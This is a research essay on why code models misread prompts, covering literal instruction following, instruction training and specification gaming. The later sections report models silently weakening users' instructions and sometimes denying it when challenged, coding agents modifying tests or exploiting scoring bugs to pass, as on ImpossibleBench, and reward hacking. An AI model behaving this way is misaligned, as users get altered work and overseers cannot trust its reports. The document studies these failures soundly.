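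The short-answer prompts also instructed the model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, which the standard prompt did not. The scoring software marked an answer wrong if it found no clear choice, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to score. Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen answers by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. That makes a large scoring problem less likely, though the long answers to these 115 problems could have been harder to score than average.

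Even if Hakim is right, this explanation doesn't fit the integer failure in "Reverse digits". The faulty line, `num = 100`, is two characters shorter than the correct one, and asking for less code wouldn't have added the quotation marks. The explanation fits the "return" failure a little better, since the task didn't need a whole function, but that program failed because it lacked a line, not because it was too long. Mistakes made while elaborating on a correct reading of the problem need a different remedy from misreadings of what the user wants.

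### Redefined meanings in newer models

More recent experiments with changed meanings still find large errors, though the strongest models handle some versions well. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units of measurement new values and asked models to answer using them. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results but did not stop models from using the values they had memorized.

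*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding version with code. Models received the complete rules of a small C-like language and were asked for the final values of a program's variables. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". Another replaced operators and keywords with symbols from a rarely used script, whose meanings a model could learn only from the rules.

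For 162 short programs, some of the scores, in per cent, were these:

| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to reason step by step | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| Llama 70B, trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 88 | 58 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
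| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |

With the new symbols, which act as a control, Llama 3.3 70B got 56% of the programs right, so it could often use unfamiliar rules. It got only 3% right when the same rules gave familiar symbols different meanings. Its main difficulty was therefore the conflict with what it had learned, as in the strong-prior tasks.

Longer reasoning didn't resolve this conflict by itself. Telling GPT-4o mini to reason step by step tripled its score with the usual meanings but lowered it from 6% to 2% with the swapped ones, probably because it applied the usual meanings more carefully in both cases. Kou and colleagues found that longer reasoning often made models stricter about the word "some", but here it did not make GPT-4o mini stricter about explicit definitions.

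Models trained for reasoning varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost solved the swapped version, while the Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning did no better than ordinary models. How the rules were written could also matter. The reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 71% with the rules behind this table but only 7% when Thimmaiah and colleagues broke the same rules into smaller steps. Gemini scored 98% with those smaller steps.

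Size alone made little difference among the weaker models. With reasoning from DeepSeek, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2% on the swapped version, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 21%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2%. With the smaller steps, all three scored 2% or 3%. The models aren't all from the same family, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no sign that more parameters were enough.

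*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with more model sizes, used the same language for an easier task. The model had to predict whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. With swapped operators and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on short programs rose from 25% at 3 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion, 74% at 14 billion and 81% at 32 billion. This rise could mean that larger models follow changed meanings better.

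But a model could score high on this test while ignoring the swap. One sixth of the programs were valid, and the rest were split equally among five kinds of error, such as using a variable before declaring it. Only division by zero involved an operator whose meaning had changed. A model that kept the usual meanings but made no other mistakes would score about five sixths, or 83%. No model scored above 81% on the short programs with swapped operators, although several scored 99% with the usual ones. Marinov and colleagues report that models got worse at identifying division by zero after the swap. The rise with size could therefore come entirely from better detection of the other errors.

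The version with new symbols gives better evidence of how well models use unfamiliar rules, because four of the five kinds of error involve a new symbol. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 16%, 32%, 78% and 72%, from the smallest model to the largest. Mistral's Ministral 3 scored 54% at 3 billion parameters, 77% at 8 billion and 91% at 14 billion. Larger models were mostly better at learning a rule from the prompt when it didn't contradict one they already knew. The tests don't show as clear an improvement when it did.

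The same conflict arises outside code when a user's definition differs from the one a model has learned. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* tested nine models on five collections of online text, using user-supplied definitions of "toxic". According to a Caltech post about the study, performance depended more on how well a model's own concept of toxicity matched the definition than on whether the model had memorized the data. So even a user who writes a careful definition may get labels that reflect the model's usual one.

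The best models can now handle swapped operators in short programs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 98%. This did not guarantee success on much longer programs, typically about 800 lines of automatically generated code. On these, Thimmaiah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% with the usual meanings to between 26% and 39% with the swapped ones, while GPT-5-mini's fell from just over 50% to between 14% and 17%. Both models are from 2025, and their more capable successors may well do better.

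## How instruction training changes literal reading

For a base model such as CodeGen-Mono, a comment in the prompt is one clue among many. Instruction training gives the request much more weight. Developers can show a model example responses, train it on people's ratings, or reward it when its output passes an automatic check, and they often combine all three. Each method can make a model less likely to ignore "as a string". Whether it also makes the model follow the letter of a request but miss the intent depends on what the examples, raters or checks favour.

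### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that satisfies it, written by a person or by another model. The training loss is the same as for a base model, except that it counts only the tokens of the response. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens, the loss is

−[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

During instruction training, the model learns to predict good responses to prompts and no longer has to predict the prompts themselves. It also learns to treat a bare command as a request and to stop when the job is done, neither of which a base model does reliably.

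Some comments in ordinary files are inaccurate, which makes a phrase such as "as a string" weaker evidence about the code that follows. Demonstrations should contain few such mismatches because developers try to leave out responses that ignore the prompt, so the phrase becomes stronger evidence. If demonstrations made the phrase 400 times as common before strings as before integers, instead of the 20 times assumed earlier, its shift in the log-odds would double from about −3.0 to about −6.0. A model with default log-odds of +3.0 in favor of integers would then write them 5% of the time instead of 50%, with no change in that default.

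Instruction training can discourage or reinforce letter-only readings, which follow a request's wording but miss its intent, depending on the demonstrations. For example, a request to write today's date to the log file doesn't say to keep the old entries. If demonstrations for similar requests add a line and leave the rest of the file intact, the model can learn this unstated requirement. But if a developer generates demonstrations in bulk and keeps every response that satisfies the literal wording, some of those responses will erase the file, and the model will learn that this is acceptable.

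### Learning from ratings

In the second method, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. A common way to fit the scores is to assume that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If this worked perfectly, the new probabilities would be

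P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where β determines the size of the penalty. With only two possible responses, one using an integer and one a string, the log-odds of the integer become

L_new = L_old + (r_integer − r_string) / β.

The larger of the two invented models in the earlier example had log-odds of +0.5 and wrote the integer 62% of the time. If 88% of raters prefer the string, the scores differ by about 2. With β = 0.5, the log-odds then fall by 4, and the model writes the integer 3% of the time. If the raters only skim the code and 55% prefer the string, the log-odds fall by 0.4, and the model still writes the integer 52% of the time. Ratings can correct only the errors that raters notice, and raters can easily overlook missing quotation marks.

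Ratings can teach a model to serve purposes the prompt doesn't state, because a rater can see that a reply is useless even when it matches the prompt's wording. But raters usually did not write the prompt and have to guess what the user wanted, so a checklist of stated requirements is easier for them to apply consistently. Guidelines based on such a checklist will tend to favour literal answers, while having raters choose the more helpful answer leaves room for additions the user never requested.

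### Learning from automatic checks

Code allows a cheaper method, in which software runs the program and assigns the reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. In "Reverse digits", the integer makes the program crash, so the string gets a reward of 1 and the integer gets 0. With β = 0.25, this difference again lowers the log-odds by 4.

In "Sum string numbers", however, a program passes whether or not it first stores the numbers as strings. Both versions earn the same reward, so training on this problem doesn't discourage the model from overriding the instruction. A developer could add a check that the variable holds a string. Automatic checks can be very effective for explicit requirements like this one.

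Tests are less suited to checking requirements that nobody wrote down. A test that looks for today's date in the log file will pass a program that erased everything else. The developer has to think of testing for the older entries. A model under strong pressure to pass may also learn to exploit whatever the tests leave out.

A model rewarded mainly by tests that call a function by name, as HumanEval's do, may also learn to answer an ambiguous "return" with a function. This training could therefore make the failure in "Matrix condition number" more common.

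### The same model before and after instruction training

The clearest way to see the effect of instruction training is to compare a base model with its instruction-trained version. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes. They gave each model the HumanEval problems twice, once unchanged and once with a comment at the top telling it to think step by step. The pass rates, in per cent, were these:

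| Size | Base, unchanged | Base, with comment | Instruction-trained, unchanged | Instruction-trained, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

The same comment helped the smallest base model and harmed its instruction-trained version. Ghoshal and colleagues hypothesize that the base model treats the comment as documentation of the kind that often comes before working code, while the instruction-trained model treats it as an order to write out its reasoning. The comment shortened the base model's answers from an average of 317 tokens to 253 and lengthened the instruction-trained model's from 227 to 339, which fits this hypothesis.

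They also point to their 512-token limit, which cut off 9.1% of the instruction-trained model's answers with the comment and 1.2% without it. This can't be the main cause, because the pass rate still fell by 14.4 percentage points among answers that fit within the limit. Writing out the reasoning seems to have made the code itself worse.

The harm disappeared at 7 billion parameters, so for this instruction, following the prompt more closely did not hurt the larger models. This result is limited to one model family. The comment had little effect on DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3 billion parameters in either version.

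The table exaggerates how much instruction training adds to a model's ability. The base models' scores on unchanged prompts hardly rise with size, which is odd for a test of programming. The smallest base model reached the token limit on 48% of the problems, probably because base models tend to keep writing after they have completed the answer. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the gap between the base and instruction-trained 1.5B models was only 6.4 points, compared with 54.8 on HumanEval. Much of the HumanEval gap probably comes from the instruction-trained model giving the kind of answer the prompt calls for.

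Ghoshal and colleagues also tried ten other opening comments, such as "Keep it simple" and "Use type hints". Across all twelve versions of the prompt, the standard deviation of the instruction-trained 1.5B Qwen model's pass rate was 5.5 points on HumanEval and 0.9 on MBPP, compared with 4.4 and 4.8 for the base model. Instruction training therefore did not make the model consistently more or less sensitive to such additions. The tests check only whether the code works, so they do not measure how well the models followed the comments.

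### Literalness as a design choice

Developers sometimes train a model to be literal on purpose. In *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI says it trained the 2025 model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors". Earlier models inferred more of what users wanted, so OpenAI warns that prompts written for them may stop working with GPT-4.1, which is less likely to infer rules that a prompt leaves implicit. But the company also says that one firm, clear sentence will almost always correct unwanted behaviour.

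The guide gives examples of the instructions such a model needs. When GPT-4.1 works as an agent, OpenAI recommends telling it to keep going until it has solved the user's problem, to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. A human colleague would take at least the first two for granted. OpenAI reports that these reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points.

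OpenAI also describes a failure that closely resembles over-literal reading, though it notes that other models share it. If a prompt requires the model to call a tool before every reply, a model that lacks the necessary information may call the tool with invented or empty inputs, which follows the rule but defeats its purpose. OpenAI suggests adding an instruction to ask the user for the missing information, a requirement the original prompt left out.

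Prompt wording matters more with a model like this. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* cautions that GPT-4.1 can take unclear or badly phrased instructions literally, with unexpected results. It may therefore serve users worse than a model that guesses more freely when they write "return" and mean "print", but it should serve them better when they write "as a string" and mean it.

Anthropic has at times moved in the same direction. In its advice on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic says it trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations, and that customers who liked the older models going "above and beyond" may now have to ask for it. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, describes Claude Opus 4.7 as more literal and less likely to add information the user didn't request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "literal instruction following" among the topics on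 which Claude Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6. The corresponding list for the next version, Sonnet 5.5, has "initiative and scope" instead.

### Separating training from size

These guides attribute literalness to training. The developers are in a good position to know, but they have not published experiments that vary only the training. Some indirect evidence supports their explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to produce diffs, a strict format that lists only the lines of a file that should change. On a benchmark that requires this format in several programming languages, GPT-4.1 more than doubled GPT-4o's score and beat GPT-4.5 by eight percentage points. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest chat model, so training for the format apparently mattered more here than size. However, the score depends on both correct code and correct formatting, so GPT-4.1 may have scored higher because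 it is better at programming.

Size can still affect how a model uses its instruction training. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests of eight instruction-trained models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about format, language, tone and similar matters. In each pair, one instruction came from the system prompt, where an application's operator sets its rules, and the other came from the user. The researchers measured how much more often a model followed the system instruction than it would have if both had arrived through the same channel.

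Among the three models from Google's Gemma 4 family, the channel had no clear effect on the smallest, E2B, an effect of +0.19 on E4B, and an effect of +0.45 on the model with 31 billion parameters. Within this family, then, larger models gave more weight to who issued an instruction. Across families, training mattered at least as much, because two Llama models had effects of −0.29 and −0.26, so they followed the system instruction less often than expected.

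This experiment measures which instruction a model follows, and a model can do very well on it whether it reads that instruction literally or freely. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, and Google may have trained them differently. The experiment with swapped Python functions found a clear decline with size in one instruction-trained family and no trend in another, so instruction training does not reliably remove or create the effects of size.

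### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document about how their models should behave and use it in training. In these documents, both companies reject purely literal reading but limit how far a model may go beyond the words of a prompt.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. The document applies the same idea to code. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should mention them but need not fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude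 can object but should still do it the user's way.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part covers how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to judge what someone wants. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they must understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover.

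In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, since they are least useful in cases that nobody anticipated. It also criticizes a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's own. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it may not act as though the user had already decided against sending it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, leaves out this second criticism and summarizes the Model Spec change as asking the model to grasp what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

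In the version published a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) already asked the model to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its literal wording. One example in that version is a model that misunderstands a request to clean up a computer desktop and deletes all the files. Another passage covers users who leave out a "not" by mistake. OpenAI also forbade the model to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user has trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but may not message the colleague itself.

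Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody outside OpenAI could override before. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give the model little help with hard cases.

The documents differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as more about character. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few absolute rules for high-stakes situations. But it prefers to explain its reasons, because a model can apply rules badly when it follows them too rigidly or meets a case their writers did not foresee. A programmer faces a similar choice between giving a model a list of requirements and explaining what the program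 is for.

In the two earlier examples, a model that met either document's standard would write `num = "100"`, which is what the user both said and wanted, and would keep the old entries in the log file. Both companies aim for this behaviour but do not claim to have achieved it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Models that quietly change the request

A model trained to consider what people really want can start to change what they asked for. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested for this with 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated, writing a staff policy, or updating an internal programming interface. All the requests were clear and lawful. Each of 15 models did each task once, and AlShikh counted a silent override whenever a model weakened or altered an instruction without saying so.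 A model could still pass if it did the work as requested and listed its objections separately.

| Model | Silent overrides (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4 |
| All 13 models other than the first two, together | 5.8 |

The rates for the two Claude models are slightly too low because they include tasks without a completed result as if they were free of overrides. Excluding those tasks raises the rates to 46.3% and 35.8%.

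These overrides also give the user the wrong output, but they differ from the one in "Reverse digits", where a familiar pattern in code probably outweighed a few words of the prompt. In these cases, the instruction conflicted with what the model's training had made it treat as good advice. When AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of the overrides, 75.4% of its replies acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgement. Another 20.0% avoided the question, denied the change or kept the added caveats. The acknowledgements are weak evidence about the cause, since chat models often agree with a user who accuses them of something.

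Capability does not easily explain the differences between developers. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol are also recent models from leading companies, yet they overrode instructions less than half as often as Fable 5.2. Training is the more likely reason. If so, the result fits poorly with Claude's constitution, which asks Claude to state objections openly, and with the literal instruction following that Anthropic describes in some earlier Claude models. A model can take the scope of a task literally, adding nothing, and still soften the content.

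The rates may not carry over to programming. The two Claude models had their highest rates in law (70.8%), sensitive personnel matters (66.7%), healthcare operations (65.4%) and finance (65.4%), where a cautious model has more to object to. If the twelve business areas had similar numbers of tasks, the rate in the other eight was about 20%. Reasonable people might also disagree about whether some drafts "weaken" an instruction. Each task was run only once, so the study can't show whether a model changes the same instructions every time.

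### Prompts that leave out details

Interpreting intent is most useful when a prompt is incomplete. *SynthDCB* (2026) measures this for agents that control devices. Their work differs from writing code but also involves unstated requirements. The researchers gave nine models the same tasks in eight styles, including direct, conversational and distracting ones. On average, the models did best with direct instructions. Colloquial wording lowered scores somewhat, and irrelevant remarks made little difference for most models.

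By far the largest fall came from implicit instructions, which deliberately leave details out. The pass rate of Astra, one of OpenAI's models, fell from about 81% with instructions written from a template to about 45% with implicit ones, a drop of 36.3 percentage points (44.7% in relative terms). Even a strong current model therefore depends heavily on details in the prompt.

The model partly understood the tasks. Its accuracy in setting the right properties of a device fell by 22.8 points, and its accuracy in answering questions fell by 14.4. A task counts as passed only if everything is right, so one wrong guess fails it. Some of the missing details may also have been impossible to guess, in which case a person given the same instructions would have failed too. Without scores for people, it is difficult to know how much of the fall reflects poor inference.

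Coding agents face the same problem on longer tasks. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the model's instructions don't settle something, it has to act on its best guess of what the user wants, and that larger jobs contain more of these gaps. A model that guesses will finish more of the job than a literal one would, but some of its guesses will be wrong, and the user may not know where they are.

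The newest guides try to correct both too little guessing and too much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For long tasks, it recommends telling the model to make reasonable assumptions that are easy to undo, state them, and continue. The model should still stop before doing anything destructive or irreversible, or if the task turns out to be significantly different from what the user described. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* addresses the opposite problem, including how to stop the model from reorganizing code that nobody asked it to touch.

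Programmers still have to write full prompts for a model that infers more. With GPT-4.1, they have to spell out the steps that a colleague would take without being told, while with the newer models they have to spell out where to stop, which existing behaviour to preserve, and which decisions they want to make themselves. OpenAI's suggested instructions for coding with GPT-6.2 include reusing the project's existing code and not writing new tests unless the user, the project or a specific risk calls for them. When the model is an agent with access to real files, leaving out these limits can do more harm than leaving out steps did with GPT-4.1.

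## Misread prompts, misalignment and specification gaming

A code model may write the wrong program because it can't write the right one, or it may be able to write the right one and still produce something else. Chen and colleagues call only the second case misalignment, and they expect it to get worse as models become more capable. The CodeGen failures may be examples, because the larger model was better at programming overall but wrote the worse program. These failures also resemble specification gaming, in which an AI system exploits a flaw in its objective, though less closely than the use of "literal" to describe both suggests.

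### Conditions for misalignment

Under one common definition, a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Chen and colleagues find this definition hard to apply to language models because it is unclear what intentions they have, if any. They think it is more accurate to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt in the style of its training files than as "trying" to help.

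They therefore propose conditions that researchers can test. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if

1. it is capable of outputting A, and
2. it is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" of something here if a better prompt, a little extra training or a change to its internals would bring the ability out without adding a new one. It also counts if the model succeeds at another task that requires the same ability. A model without intentions could meet both conditions for misalignment, which are sufficient but not necessary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has unsolved problems.

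Many ordinary errors also meet the first condition. The largest CodeGen-Mono model, for example, could solve many HumanEval problems that it usually failed. Some of these rare successes may have been luck, but distinguishing misalignment from plain unreliability still depends mostly on the second condition.

### Do the CodeGen failures meet the conditions?

In "Reverse digits", the user would prefer `num = "100"`. The 16.1B model could almost certainly have written this line, since it put an empty string in `result` two turns later and wrote `pos = "B"` in "Cup swap". Putting quotation marks around 100 in the prompt would probably have produced the right answer, although Nijkamp and colleagues do not report trying this.

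It is less clear whether the model could tell a user who wants a string from one who wants an integer. Its next line loops over `num` as if it were a string, but the instruction for that turn mentions characters, so the loop doesn't show that "as a string" had any effect. If the phrase made the model much more likely to write a quotation mark, the model would already be responding differently to the two requests. If not, a little extra training, such as teaching it to label prompts by the type they ask for, might still get the model to distinguish them.

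The "return" failure in "Matrix condition number" is a weaker candidate for misalignment. The model could have printed the result, as it did in other problems, but the prompt didn't mention printing, and a function was a reasonable answer. If a competent programmer couldn't tell from this prompt what the user wanted, the model's failure to do so is not misalignment.

In "Detect digits", the smaller model wrote a function that checked only the first character of a string, possibly because it was unable to write the correct loop. If no change to the prompt would get it to do so, Chen and colleagues would call it incompetent rather than misaligned.

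### Correct and buggy examples

Chen and colleagues tested Codex for misalignment using buggy code. For each of 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug that programmers often make, such as an off-by-one error or a single-character typo. One solution is meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but it uses the variable `s` (the whole sentence) instead of `i` (the current word), so it sorts the letters of the whole sentence again for every word.

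The researchers then tested Codex models of different sizes on 158 HumanEval problems. Some prompts began with three other problems and their correct solutions, drawn at random from the set of 30. Others began with three problems and their buggy solutions, and others had no solved problems. In another version, the researchers added a comment after the buggy solutions with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

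Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code helped a little, but most of the gap remained. Larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones after buggy solutions, so a user with buggy code was on average better off with the larger model, unlike the user in the two CodeGen examples.

Codex scored higher when its prompt contained correct solutions, which shows that it could write better code and meets the first condition. For the second, Chen and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a little extra training would enable the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. The assumption is safe, but the condition is perhaps too easy to meet, since a simple text search could find a fixed comment without recognizing what the user wants.

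Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that the result shows only that the model is fragile. If the buggy examples are very unlike anything in the training data, the model may no longer be capable of writing good code after them, and the first condition would fail. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose bugs that should be common there.

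This reply makes it less likely that the prompts were too strange for the model, but it doesn't show that the model was continuing a pattern of bugs. Jones and Steinhardt later addressed a similar question by checking whether wrong programs contained the particular error they had predicted, and the same check would help here. If the programs that failed after buggy solutions mostly had subtle bugs of the same kind, Codex was probably continuing the file in its existing style. If they failed in many different ways, confusion would be a better explanation. Chen and colleagues report pass rates but not the types of error.

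The gap can also grow in percentage points just because the larger model starts with a higher pass rate. Suppose that buggy examples lower a small model's pass rate from 10% to 8% and a large model's from 40% to 32%. The gap rises from 2 percentage points to 8, but both models lose a fifth of their correct programs. Chen and colleagues infer from the trend that misalignment would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, parameters and training. The experiment is better evidence that it would persist than that it would get worse.

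Chen and colleagues are more worried about future models. They suggest that a very capable model trained on users' approval might write obscure code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. Codex's training did not reward it for looking good to users, which matters for any comparison with specification gaming.

### What counts as specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robotic arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm learned to turn the block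 upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the reward, not to the learning algorithm, which found an efficient way to earn it. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. They point out that the same inventiveness is welcome when the specification is right. AlphaGo surprised experts with an unusual move in its Go match against Lee Sedol, and the move helped it win, as its designers wanted.

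These are the main differences between the CodeGen failures, the Lego example and a coding agent that exploits its tests:

| | CodeGen failures | Lego arm | Coding agent that exploits tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people specify | A prompt in English | A reward based on height | A task in English and a set of tests |
| What the system optimizes | Prediction of existing text, during training | The reward, during training | Often a reward for passing tests, in training, and then test results as it revises its work |
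| Does the error earn a higher score? | No | Yes | Yes, on the tests that the agent can see |
| Are there signs that it can tell the intent? | No evidence either way | No | Yes, in several recent models |

For a base model such as CodeGen-Mono, the prompt is evidence about what text comes next, not an objective. Even if it were an objective, the integer in "Reverse digits" wouldn't satisfy it, because the prompt specified a string. The function in "Matrix condition number" comes closer, since it fits one reading of the request.

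It can be hard to tell whether a model's odd habit comes from familiar text or from a reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, describes an example from OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and their answers were then used to train new models, which mentioned creatures too. A user who saw only the goblins might have blamed a default pattern in the training text instead of the reward.

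### The argument from misreading to gaming

A simple argument connects the two kinds of failure:

1. As models improve, they get better at their training objective.
2. The training objective differs from what users want.
3. Therefore, the difference shows more clearly as models improve.

If this is sound, the CodeGen failures and specification gaming have a common source, and both should become more frequent in stronger models.

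The first premise is well supported for next-token prediction, where the loss falls steadily with model size. It is less certain for reinforcement learning, since a larger model can get stuck on a poor strategy. But developers keep the training methods that raise rewards, so the premise is reasonable there too.

The second premise, that the training objective differs from what users want, is also true, though the size of the difference varies. A model trained to imitate typical code can also reproduce its bugs. Instruction training brings the objective closer to what users want, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim for more than literal obedience. Some difference remains because raters miss errors and tests are incomplete.

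The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Predicting code well requires knowledge of Python, which helps users on most prompts. Getting better at the objective harms users only on prompts where the objective favours something they don't want.

A small calculation shows what this could mean. Let c be the probability that a model produces whatever its training objective favours, and let p be the share of prompts on which the user wants something else. Assume that the user gets a good result on ordinary prompts whenever the model produces the favoured output, and on the conflicting prompts whenever it doesn't. The overall success rate is then

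(1 − p) × c + p × (1 − c).

With p = 0.05, raising c from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts overall success from 59% to 86% but lowers success on the conflicting prompts from 40% to 10%. As long as conflicts make up less than half the prompts, a better model helps users on average. The assumption about conflicting prompts favors weak models, which may write nonsense instead. Still, the example matches the pattern in the CodeGen results, where the larger model did better overall and worse on some problems.

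The argument therefore also needs the premise that larger models do worse on prompts where the objective conflicts with what the user wants. For "Reverse digits" and "Matrix condition number", this is a guess. Chance, extra passes through the training data and a general habit of writing functions could produce the same pattern. Even if the guess is right, the argument implies only that larger models will fail on particular kinds of prompt, not that they serve users worse in general.

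Krakovna and colleagues make a more specific argument for specification gaming. If a reward is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended. A poorer algorithm may never find it and so may end up closer to the intention. Unlike the general argument, this explains how improvement itself could lead to the error. It applies when a system searches for high-scoring behaviour and an exploit is harder to find than a legitimate partial solution.

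### The CodeGen errors earned nothing

The main objection to grouping the CodeGen failures with specification gaming is that exploits persist because they are rewarded, while these errors lowered the larger model's benchmark score. The integer made one program crash, and the uncalled function left the other with no useful output.

A program that always prints "False" would pass four of the five test cases for "Matrix condition number". Nijkamp and colleagues looked for problems that meaningless programs could pass and revised them, but they seem to have missed this one. A system that had learned to exploit the benchmark would print "False", but the larger CodeGen model wrote a sensible comparison that never ran.

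One could reply that the benchmark is the wrong score to consider, because CodeGen-Mono wasn't trained on it. The model was trained to predict text. Some files have careless comments, so an integer may sometimes be a good prediction even after a comment containing "as a string". In that case, the model failed the user by doing well at its training objective.

This is a fair point about the second premise, but it doesn't make the failure a case of gaming. Next-token training never runs the programs a model writes, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't reinforce an exploit because the exploit worked. Reinforcement learning could make an error that began as a misreading more common, but only if the tests or raters happened to reward it.

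### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Evidence that more capable systems can exploit a flawed reward more than weaker ones predates coding agents. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied reinforcement learning in simulated settings such as traffic control. More capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on the flawed reward but lower on the intended measure. In some cases, an agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it passed a certain level of capability.

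Coding agents now have similar opportunities to game specifications. They can read files, run tests and revise their work many times, and developers often reward them during training for passing tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported increasingly clear cases in which models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. "Reward hacking" is a common name for specification gaming aimed at a reward or a measurement.

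It can be hard to distinguish an exploit from an unlucky honest attempt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that can't be passed honestly. The researchers changed the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. The prompt told the agent to follow the description, report faulty tests and leave them unchanged. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers call the pass rate a cheating rate.

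GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which are based on real software projects, when a single expected answer in each was changed. It cheated on 54% when a test contradicting an existing one was added instead. On LiveCodeBench, a set of smaller programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of tasks with one changed answer. The difference may be due partly to the tasks and partly to the software around the model, which offered more tools on SWE-bench.

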